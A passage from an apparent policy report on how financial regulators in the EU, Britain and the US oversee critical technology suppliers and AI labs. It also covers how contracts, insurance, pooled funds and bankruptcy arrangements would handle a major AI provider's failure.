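These penalties apply when a supplier withholds information, but not when it leaves a weakness unrepaired. When an inspection finds a weakness, the Lead Overseer can only recommend a remedy. The supplier must report what it has done and can be fined if it doesn't, but it may reject the recommendation if it explains why. The overseer can then publicize the refusal. As a last resort, national supervisors can order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service.

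That last step is hard to use against a supplier that few customers can replace, because the order would cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. Clearing regulators have more direct powers. Finansinspektionen could have closed Nasdaq Clearing, but instead fined it more than half its annual turnover.

DORA does not expressly let the Lead Overseer run its own tests on a supplier's systems. Suppliers are mostly tested through their customers. Large financial firms must simulate attacks on their live systems at least every three years and include the suppliers that support those systems.

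The law could still be useful if the authorities designated an AI lab. A Lead Overseer could demand the computing contracts that outsiders know only from press reports and prospectuses, and learn which labs share a data center. It could also advise the lab against using a subcontractor outside the EU if the arrangement supported critical financial work and posed a clear and serious risk to financial stability. It might examine arrangements such as Anthropic's lease of a rival's machines in Memphis.

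But the leading labs are American, and the Lead Overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the local authorities, once notified, do not object. Otherwise it has to work from documents. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, Risk.net, 2026) reported that control over cloud providers could be limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. The overseers are also few, with about 30 from 2026 for 19 companies that include some of the largest in the world, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*.

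### Britain's nine critical third parties

In Britain the Treasury designates suppliers, usually on the regulators' recommendation. It considers how important a supplier's services are to essential financial activities, and how many and which firms rely on them (HM Treasury, 2024). Designation takes about six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers) and the FCA then oversee the supplier together.

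The first four designations, which took effect on July 13, 2026, cover the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). Five more take effect on November 17 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). They cover BlackRock, for its investment software, and Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which supply data, payments technology and trade processing.

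No stand-alone AI lab is among the nine. Oversight applies only to particular services that the financial system depends on, and the government's announcements do not mention hosted AI models. The Treasury expects the list to stay short, but the law sets no maximum.

A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA may strengthen the case for adding a lab. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that 53 percent of the AI systems that matter most to the firms use AI from outside suppliers. This figure measures reliance on outside suppliers as a group, not on any one of them.

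British regulators can make and enforce rules for critical suppliers, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The current rules come from policy statements that the regulators issued in 2024, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Government announces first CTP designations* (2026). Suppliers must test whether they could keep each important service going through a severe but plausible disruption. They must also write a plan for handling major incidents and rehearse it with a sample of the financial firms they serve.

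A rehearsal with an AI lab could start from the June withdrawal or the September outages. If the firms taking part had to name their backups, they might find that most of them had chosen the same one. But a rehearsal with one supplier can't show what happens when several fail together. That would take a joint exercise, like the one in which 38 clearinghouses practiced handling the default of a member they all shared.

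Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Bloomberg are on both the EU and British lists of critical suppliers. In January 2026 the two sides agreed to cooperate on oversight, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). Both regimes protect only the financial sector. DORA requires the Lead Overseer to limit disruption to a supplier's other customers, but the Overseer has no duty to check whether a hospital could manage without that supplier.

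### A clearinghouse's duties, one by one

A clearinghouse needs a license and must meet detailed rules before it can clear trades. The table shows which of its main duties have an equivalent for critical technology suppliers.

| Duty of a clearinghouse | EU critical supplier | British critical supplier |
|---|---|---|
| License to operate | None | None |
| Minimum capital | None | None |
| Default fund paid in advance | None | None |
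| Daily stress tests | Partial, through reviews and customers' tests | Partial, through regular disruption tests |
| Rules on who may join | Reversed, since customers vet the supplier | Reversed |
| Recovery plan | Partial, since overseers can recommend changes | Partial, through the incident plan |
| Authority that can take over | None | None |

The supplier rules come closest to clearinghouse rules on stress tests and recovery plans. The supplier tests are about time, such as how many hours a service can be down, while a clearinghouse's tests are about money. Testing for time suits AI fairly well, because a customer in an outage needs a working model more urgently than compensation. But a model that gave wrong advice on time could still pass.

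The UK rules also require critical suppliers to plan for an orderly handover when a service ends, to another supplier if necessary, and for the return of customers' data. This resembles porting, but it works better for records stored in a cloud than for work built on a model, which the customer would still have to retest.

Nasdaq Clearing had to ensure that its members could bear the risks they brought. DORA instead puts the duty on the customer, requiring a bank to vet its supplier and keep an exit plan for critical work. That plan is DORA's closest equivalent to margin.

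EU law requires a clearinghouse to hold enough capital to pay for winding down its business, with a minimum of six months of operating costs. For Anthropic, that minimum would be some $23 billion if its quarterly costs were about as high as its second-quarter revenue. Such a reserve could keep a bankrupt lab's models running while its customers moved elsewhere, but it would not have helped with the Memphis failure or the June order.

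No authority is responsible for taking over a failing AI lab and keeping its models available, and doing so would be harder than taking over a clearinghouse. A clearinghouse's value lies largely in contracts and collateral, which officials can read from its records. Keeping a model running takes engineers, rented machines and suppliers who expect prompt payment. The power to take over a lab might still be worthwhile if used only to give customers time to switch. The Pentagon had about 100 days to move two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, which suggests that a takeover of a few weeks would be too short.

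Clearinghouses depend on the same technology companies. Alexander (2026) reported in *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors* that supervisors and risk managers saw this concentration as an obstacle to resilience.

### "Systemic risk" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses the phrase "systemic risk" for dangers from the most capable general-purpose models that can spread through the products built on them, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Its provider must then test it for serious dangers, reduce them, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, about six times DORA's limit.

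The threshold measures the computation used to train a model, so a smaller model could fall below it even if every bank in Europe used it. The Commission can still bring such a model under these rules by designating it, and one factor it considers is whether at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. But the resulting duties address the harm the model might do, and do not require spare capacity, a tested backup or notice before withdrawal.

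### What European and global authorities warn about

*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), written for the ESRB's scientific committee, identifies five sources of financial crises and examines which features of AI would worsen each one. It concludes that the concentration of providers would worsen four of the five. A few providers could become highly connected hubs, their customers could take on similar risks, and switching costs would make it hard for customers to leave a provider in trouble.

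They come close to comparing AI providers with clearinghouses, which they list among services with few substitutes and call "central nodes of the financial system that cannot fail". They also suggest "skin-in-the-game" requirements to give AI providers a stake in the outcome. But they model these on mortgage borrowers and hedge-fund managers who put in their own money, and they do not propose an amount or say who would hold it. They add that such a rule would first need clear legal responsibility for harm that AI causes.

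They think existing tools are probably sufficient once regulators adjust them, but they also write that the concentration and similarity of AI models may require fundamental changes. Both can be true if the adjusted tools are enough for banks but not for AI providers. Financial authorities can make a bank hold more capital in case its AI fails, but they can do little to make the provider safer because it is not a financial firm and is usually based outside the EU.

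DORA covers more than suppliers' cloud services, although Cecchetti and colleagues describe it that narrowly in a footnote. The 2025 list of critical suppliers includes telephone companies and sellers of financial data. The law also lets overseers advise on contract terms that create single points of failure. But Cecchetti and colleagues are right that its purpose is to keep services running, which leaves out shared errors.

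Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bankers before their meetings of August 31 and September 1, 2026. According to the board's summary of the letter (FSB, 2026), the most advanced models could change the speed, scale and cost of cyberattacks enough to damage confidence across markets. The summary includes a request that authorities support safe release of the models, but it does not mention dependence on a few providers.

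The European Central Bank examined that dependence in a paper published on November 18. Its researchers found that financial firms can share a risk through one provider even if they use its AI for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). A bank could also be hurt through borrowers that depend on the same provider. The researchers called for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers. They relied on surveys, evidence from banks and funds, and earlier research, so the paper identifies ways a failure could spread but does not measure how much damage would follow.

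### Audits and bills in the United States

The United States has no list of critical technology suppliers like Europe's, but its bank regulators have long had the power to examine companies that do work for banks. Its newer measures are based on the dangers posed by the models themselves.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027, so the companies will probably choose their auditors before they know the standards. Hiring their own auditors could also create the conflict of interest that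 rating agencies had before 2008, when the firms that issued securities paid for the ratings.

Members of Congress have put forward three larger proposals, which the newsletter Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law.

| Proposal | Main sponsor | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
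| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | One Republican backer | Government evaluators inside the companies, and liability for unintended harm to third parties |

All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate models and let the government block dangerous ones. States could keep stricter laws. The SAFE AI draft would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

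Approval before release is the closest equivalent to a clearinghouse's license. It would also make another order like June's less likely, because officials would raise their objections before any customer had built on the model. A power to block models already in use could lead to another such order unless the law also limits emergency orders. The new regulator would be part of the department that issued the June order.

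### The case against heavier rules

Compliance has large fixed costs, which weigh most on small companies. If reports, audits and tests cost €10 million a year, that is 0.02 percent of sales for a lab with €50 billion in sales and 10 percent for one with €100 million. The rule would then protect the leading labs from new competitors and make customers more dependent on those labs.

Designation avoids much of this problem because only the largest suppliers carry the duties. But it can favor those suppliers in another way, if cautious banks prefer suppliers that regulators already inspect. Kenyon and Green worried about this sort of privilege when they advised regulators not to endorse any one source of prices. The FCA stresses that designation is not authorization and that financial firms remain responsible for their suppliers, but purchasing departments may overlook the distinction.

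British regulators are consulting until January 19, 2027 on how to recover the cost of their oversight, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). Suppliers can pass such charges on, so customers would probably pay them. EU authorities are under pressure to simplify regulation. The research institute SAFE (2026) noted that ESMA published a report on reducing the regulatory burden alongside its plans for 2027.

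Others would rely on competition. Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026) describes a paper by techUK, a British technology trade association, that recommends more competition and choice among AI and cloud suppliers. TechUK's members have an interest in lighter rules, but choice reduces the power of any one supplier. It helps less in an emergency that sends everyone to the same backup.

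Outside suppliers caused about a third of the technology failures in the first annual DORA report, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026), so heavier rules for suppliers would do little about the other two-thirds. But a count of failures gives a fault at one bank the same weight as a supplier's fault that stops fifty banks. ESMA's records of clearinghouse incidents also suggest that suppliers' faults are overrepresented among the longer stoppages.

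Cecchetti and colleagues warn that regulating too early can slow useful development and that waiting too long can mean losing control, so they favor introducing rules in stages. The easiest stage in Europe would need no new law. If the authorities designated an AI lab under DORA, they could ask for its computing contracts, incident reports and list of subcontractors, and keep the answers confidential while they decided whether to do more.

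## Who would pay for a large AI failure? Contracts, insurance and pooled funds

European and British regulators want critical suppliers to avoid failures, but their rules don't settle who pays when one happens. For AI, that depends mainly on contracts and insurance, which currently leave most of a large loss with the customer.

### What providers promise their customers

A business that accepts Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* can generally claim at most the "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months". It cannot claim lost profits, lost data or the cost of buying a substitute. Anthropic supplies its answers "as is", and the customer must check them. Anthropic owes nothing if it suspends the service because a law forbids it or because a supplier has cut Anthropic off. A customer who lost access because of an order like the one in June 2026 would therefore have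 no claim.

OpenAI sets the same 12-month limit in its services agreement of May 2025, except for gross negligence and willful misconduct, and generally excludes lost profits. That exclusion was still in place on August 19, 2026, according to *OpenAI business terms* from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in such contracts. Anthropic's limit for private individuals is lower, at six months' fees or $100, whichever is larger, according to ConductAtlas.

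Suppose a company pays Anthropic $10,000 a month, and a faulty answer costs it $500,000 in refunds to its own clients and $1.5 million in lost business. The company couldn't recover the lost business. To recover any of the refunds, it would have to show that Anthropic broke a promise, and the contract includes no promise that answers are accurate. Even if it succeeded, it would get $120,000, equal to a year's fees and 6 percent of its total loss.

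There is a case for such limits on liability, because the provider earns only a few cents from a request and doesn't know whether the answer will go into a birthday card or a bridge design. The customer does know, and can check the answer or buy insurance. But the customer can't examine the model for hidden faults, and only the provider can repair them. The limits also protect the provider less than they seem to, because if a shared failure gave every customer a valid claim for the maximum at once, the provider would owe about a year's revenue.

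Both companies accept unlimited liability for one risk. They promise to defend business customers against claims that their services infringe copyright or other intellectual property, and the 12-month limit doesn't apply. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, lists these uncapped promises among the risks that Anthropic disclosed to investors, along with a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover. The limits on other claims are therefore a commercial choice, and large customers may be able to negotiate higher ones.

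A contract binds only the companies that signed it. A patient harmed by a hospital's AI system never agreed to limit the provider's liability and can sue, although it may be difficult to prove that the model was at fault. The draft SAFE AI Act in Congress would make such claims easier. Claims from outsiders like this patient are the ones that could exceed what a provider owns.

### What insurers cover in 2026

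*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of March 2026, over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was unintended "silent coverage" under policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Insurers collect no premium for this risk and often can't tell how much of it they carry.

Insurers have begun to remove AI cover from general liability policies. Since January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording in the United States, has offered them a clause that excludes generative AI. W.R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions, and state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of the forms submitted so far. A few specialist insurers now sell explicit cover for invented answers, data leaks and similar faults, with limits of up to $50 million. According to Trout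 and colleagues, the largest users will need ten to a hundred times as much.

Even the new policies may leave out a provider's own failure, the loss a customer can do least to prevent. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude it for now, because so many policyholders depend on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. An insurer that sells 1,000 policies with limits of $5 million each could owe up to $5 billion for a single fault at one provider. Cyber insurers already know this problem from cloud outages, as Insurance Business' *The Fed just doubled its AI risk warning* (2026) points out.

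It would also be hard to apply. To decide whether the model or the customer's own software caused a mistake, an investigator may need to run the same request on the model alone. This test requires detailed logs and may be impossible if the provider has since replaced the model.

Insurers and customers would also dispute what counts as one event. After the attacks on the World Trade Center, billions of dollars in insurance payments depended on whether the attacks counted as one event or two. Suppose a policy pays up to $10 million per event, after the customer covers the first $1 million, and a faulty model makes 20 bad decisions that cost $800,000 each. If the fault counts as one event, the loss is $16 million and the insurer pays $10 million. If each decision is a separate event, every loss falls below $1 million and the insurer pays nothing.

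The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which publishes a safety standard for AI agents and would gain from a larger insurance market. His many co-authors include people from insurers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI. The low limits they report fit what Anthropic has told investors. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports the company as saying that there may be no single insurer with the capacity to cover such an event.

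### How American nuclear operators share the cost

The closest working model outside finance is the American scheme for nuclear accidents. Electric companies would not build reactors without a limit on what an accident could cost them, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Each reactor site must buy about $500 million of private liability insurance. Under a pool Congress added in 1975, if an accident causes more harm than that insurance covers, every reactor operator must contribute, including those that had nothing to do with it. Operators pay into the pool only after such an accident.

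Trout and colleagues put the pool at about $13 billion. That figure seems to predate the latest inflation adjustment, in 2023, which raised the maximum contribution to about $158 million per reactor, or roughly $15 billion across some 95 reactors. An operator pays at most about $25 million a year for each reactor, so collecting the full amount could take more than six years.

| Harm to the public | Private insurance pays | All operators pay | Cost per reactor | Not covered |
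|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $4.5 billion | $47 million | 0 |
| $30 billion | $500 million | $15 billion | $158 million | $14.5 billion |

The industry owes nothing above that level. Trout and colleagues describe the government as paying the rest, but the law commits Congress only to decide what to do and doesn't set an amount.

Critics have long called the cap a hidden subsidy, because operators don't pay for insurance against the worst accidents. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at ¥21.5 trillion, then nearly $190 billion. Compensation and decontamination made up more than half of that, and were alone several times what the American scheme could pay. Every large reactor also owes the same maximum contribution, however safely its operator runs it.

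The payments may also come due when operators can least afford them. Japan had shut down all its reactors within 14 months of Fukushima, so even operators that had no accident lost the income from their reactors. A promise to pay after an accident therefore carries wrong-way risk, as a clearinghouse's cash call does.

Trout and colleagues judge the scheme a success. It persuaded insurers to enter the market and has earned the government a modest net income. But this evidence is weaker than it seems, because no accident has ever drawn on the operators' pool. Private insurers alone paid the claims from the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the worst at an American nuclear power plant.

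### Proposals to insure AI developers

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed a similar arrangement for the developers of the most advanced models. It would apply to events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Of the companies in the chain, only the developer would be liable, even if it had not been careless. Its liability would be capped, and it would have to buy insurance to cover it.

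One of his reasons is that a company can't lose more than it owns, as with CLAM in Paris. If a developer has $10 billion and its model might cause $100 billion of harm, it has no financial reason to worry about the last $90 billion. An insurer that has to pay more of the loss has a reason to inspect the developer and charge it more for taking risks. Compulsory insurance should also restrain the developer that most underestimates the danger, which is the one most willing to go ahead.

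An insurer with a handful of customers can't spread its risk well. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues for a single dedicated insurer, possibly a mutual, which is owned by its customers. AI companies could lend it engineers, as the nuclear industry does. The premiums would be high but affordable for the leading developers. If a developer had a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss, the average cost would be $100 million a year. Even a premium five times that size would be less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its current rate.

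Trout and colleagues (2026) add other sources of money on top of a mutual. Insurers could sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The buyers pay in advance and the money sits in a trust, so it is certain to be available, as with a clearinghouse's default fund. But paying in advance makes the bonds expensive, and they supply only about 0.5 percent of cover in the cyber market. If the company at fault could not pay for all the harm, a law could require the rest of the industry to contribute, and the government would cover whatever remained.

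Trout and colleagues want governments to commit themselves beforehand because of what happened after September 11, 2001. Insurers suddenly excluded terrorism, and construction projects and airlines that needed the cover to satisfy their lenders stopped until governments stepped in. Trout and colleagues estimate that if insurers withdrew in the same way after an AI disaster with $100 billion of direct damage, the lost output could reach several trillion dollars. That estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a chain of assumptions about panic, but insurers do sometimes withdraw like this. They acknowledge that the American terrorism program, which charges insurers nothing in advance, seems to have encouraged carelessness.

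Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposed that the government charge each developer a risk-based fee for its guarantee. Nobody has the accident records to calculate such a fee, so experts, including some at the developers, would estimate the danger. To encourage honesty, the government would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an answer and predicts what the others will answer. The method rewards answers that prove more common than the group predicted. It works best with many independent respondents, but the staff of a few labs could agree on their answers in advance, so outside experts would have to outnumber them.

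The fees would help fund safety research through a formula that favors projects with several backers. A project's total budget is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If three developers give $1 million each, the project gets $9 million, of which $6 million is public money. If one developer gives $3 million alone, the project gets no public money.

### A default fund for AI providers

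None of these proposals copies a clearinghouse's default fund exactly. Suppose the providers paid $20 billion into a fund in proportion to their shares of API spending in Menlo Ventures' figures. Anthropic would put in $11 billion, OpenAI $6.2 billion, Google $1.8 billion and the rest of the industry $1 billion. As in clearing, the fund would first use the contribution of the company at fault.

| Event | Harm ($ billion) | Paid by those at fault | Paid by other members | Not covered |
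|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google causes a moderate loss | 10 | 1.8 | 8.2 | 0 |
| Anthropic causes a larger loss | 20 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI fail together | 40 | 17.2 | 2.8 | 20 |
| Anthropic causes a catastrophe | 100 | 11 | 9 | 80 |

When the two largest providers fail together, they supply almost all the money themselves, so the fund adds little to what they could have set aside alone. The nuclear pool doesn't have this weakness because no single reactor accounts for much more than 1 percent of it.

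Providers could also plausibly fail together. Two of them may rent machines in the same data center or make the same mistakes, and the public may not distinguish between them. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could hurt Anthropic's business. If one provider's model caused a disaster and governments stopped all similar models, every member of the fund would lose revenue just as the fund needed refilling.

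Members of this fund would post no margin, because a model that has never caused a disaster has no record of losses from which to calculate it. A provider's own wealth is a partial substitute. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But the company hasn't pledged that money to victims, and its landlords and lenders would claim it too. How much more it could raise depends on its share price, which would presumably collapse after a disaster.

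The largest harms would cost more than any fund could pay. Trout and colleagues estimate that private insurers could cover losses in the low tens of billions of dollars. They put the direct health losses from the COVID-19 pandemic at over $10 trillion in the United States alone, and some experts fear that AI could help someone cause another pandemic. Nolan reports that Anthropic tells investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". No fund can compensate anyone for extinction, so insurance can help with that risk only by making an accident less likely.

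### Paying later, paying by risk and watching rivals

A fund that collected money only after an accident, as the nuclear pool does, would avoid leaving $20 billion idle. Suppose the harm is $50 billion and the members pay it off over ten years. Anthropic's 55 percent share would be $2.75 billion a year, about 4 percent of its annualized third-quarter revenue. If its revenue fell by half after the accident, the payments would take 8 percent, which most companies could still afford. But victims need money at once, so someone would have to lend it, much as Hong Kong's government did in 1987, expecting repayment from levies on later trading.

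Basing each provider's contribution to a pooled fund on its risk would reward care. If a provider has a 0.5 percent chance each year of causing a $20 billion loss, a fair contribution is $100 million a year. A safety measure that halves the chance would save the provider $50 million a year, which may cover the cost of the measure. Under a flat fee, the provider would save nothing. A 0.5 percent chance is hard to measure for something that has never happened. But tests can show that one provider's security is worse than another's, which is enough to rank them and charge the less secure one more, even if the total is a guess.

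A pool with few members is worse at covering losses but better at supervising its members. If 95 reactors share a loss of $9.5 billion equally, each pays $100 million. Four equal AI providers would each pay about $2.4 billion, 24 times as much, so each would have a much stronger reason to make sure that the others were careful. Trout and colleagues credit Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that covers operators' own losses, with an important part in how the American nuclear industry supervises itself. Vipra and Korinek likewise suggested in 2023 that a concentrated market might lead AI companies to take more account of the harm from accidents.

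Electric companies, however, rarely compete for the same customers, so they can share what they know about safety without losing a commercial advantage. AI labs compete for the same customers and guard their methods. A lab that inspected a rival could copy its work or exaggerate its dangers to slow it down. The mutual's own staff could do the inspections and keep the details secret, and outsiders on its board could stop the leading labs from setting contributions that small companies can't afford. Even then, all the members might prefer low standards that cost them little, so a regulator would have to check the mutual itself.

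### Could a leading provider go bankrupt?

A provider can also fail for ordinary financial reasons, without harming anyone first. Fortune reported that Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing of November 2, 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, so the commitments equal more than 13 years of current revenue. Spread evenly over ten years, the payments would be about $90 billion a year, so Anthropic has to keep growing to meet them.

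Its revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier, and its operating loss for the quarter was only $567 million. Mowshowitz notes that it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year and had spent very little of the $141 billion it had raised. Its initial public offering in November raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press, most of which presumably went to the company. It can also leave some contracts early, including its SpaceX lease in Memphis. Bankruptcy therefore looks unlikely in the near future.

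After a serious accident, businesses that pay an AI developer by usage could stop buying within days, while the developer's computing bills would continue for years. The developer would then face victims' claims while its sales were falling.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a comparable list of its commitments, but one long-term obligation is known in outline. OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft, and the companies have agreed to cap the total at $38 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue sharing at $38 billion* (2026), which cites a report by The Information. These payments fall when revenue falls, so they're less dangerous in a crisis than a fixed bill for machines.

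A provider's bankruptcy would also hurt its suppliers. Arias-Barrera, in *Concentration Risk by Architecture*, puts the commitments of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at $969 billion, including $662 billion for data-center leases that have not yet begun. If a large AI customer stopped paying, companies that had built or leased data centers for it would still owe their landlords and lenders. Oracle is the weakest of the five, with a credit rating two steps above junk and debt more than 4.6 times its equity. American regulators have not designated any of the five as systemically important.

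### Keeping a bankrupt provider's models running

The best reason to expect a bankrupt provider's models to survive is that they would still be valuable. If customers pay more for answers than those answers cost to produce, creditors gain by keeping the service open. A rival or a cloud company might buy the whole business. Anthropic's terms let it transfer customers' contracts to such a buyer without asking each customer, which is simpler than porting clients one by one. The buyer could change the prices and terms with 30 days' notice. If the buyer were already a leading provider, the sale would make the market even more concentrated.

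The difficult period would be the weeks before a sale. Someone would have to secure four things.

The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are the easiest to preserve, since a computer can copy them in hours. Software buyers sometimes have an independent company hold a copy of a program in case the seller goes bankrupt, and a provider could deposit its weights in the same way. But each copy is another target for thieves. A copy is also useless without the software that runs it, and a provider that uses several kinds of chip may need a different version for each.

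Staff are harder to keep. Much of their pay is typically in shares, which would be nearly worthless, and rivals would be trying to hire them. The company would need to offer cash bonuses within days to keep the engineers who know how to run the service, but it would be short of cash.

The machines belong largely to other companies, which would also be among the largest unpaid creditors. Anthropic's operating costs were about $17.6 billion in the third quarter, or $190 million a day. At that rate, operating for another 100 days would cost $19 billion. The Pentagon took about that long to move two-thirds of its AI work elsewhere. If stopping the training of new models halved the cost, the total would be $9.5 billion. Customers' payments would cover part of that, but many customers might already have left.

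The last requirement is legal authority. American bankruptcy law would help at first. It lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes, stops creditors from seizing its property, and generally prevents suppliers from ending a contract merely because their customer has filed for bankruptcy. A contract term that lets a supplier leave for any reason on 90 days' notice is harder to override. The company must also pay for new supplies as it uses them, so it would need a lender straight away.

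Bankruptcy law protects a failed AI company's creditors, but its customers have little right to continued service. Anthropic can end a contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. OpenAI's agreement lets either side terminate if the other enters insolvency proceedings, although American courts often refuse to enforce such clauses against the bankrupt company. A bankruptcy judge choosing between a quick sale of the model weights and three more months of service for hospitals would have to consider mainly how much the creditors would recover.

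Resolving a failed clearinghouse means putting its essential services first, but the American power to take over failing financial companies doesn't cover AI labs. A similar but narrow law for AI could let an official keep suppliers and key staff working for a fixed period, borrow public money to pay them, and decide which customers to serve first. The loan would rank ahead of older debts, as the Hong Kong government's did, so taxpayers would lose money only if the business was worth less than the loan.

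For the law to work, the provider would also need to have written and tested a plan beforehand, listing the machines, people and contracts needed to answer requests without training new models. The provider would have to separate that part of the business from the rest while it was still solvent, because an official arriving on the day of the bankruptcy would not have time to do so.
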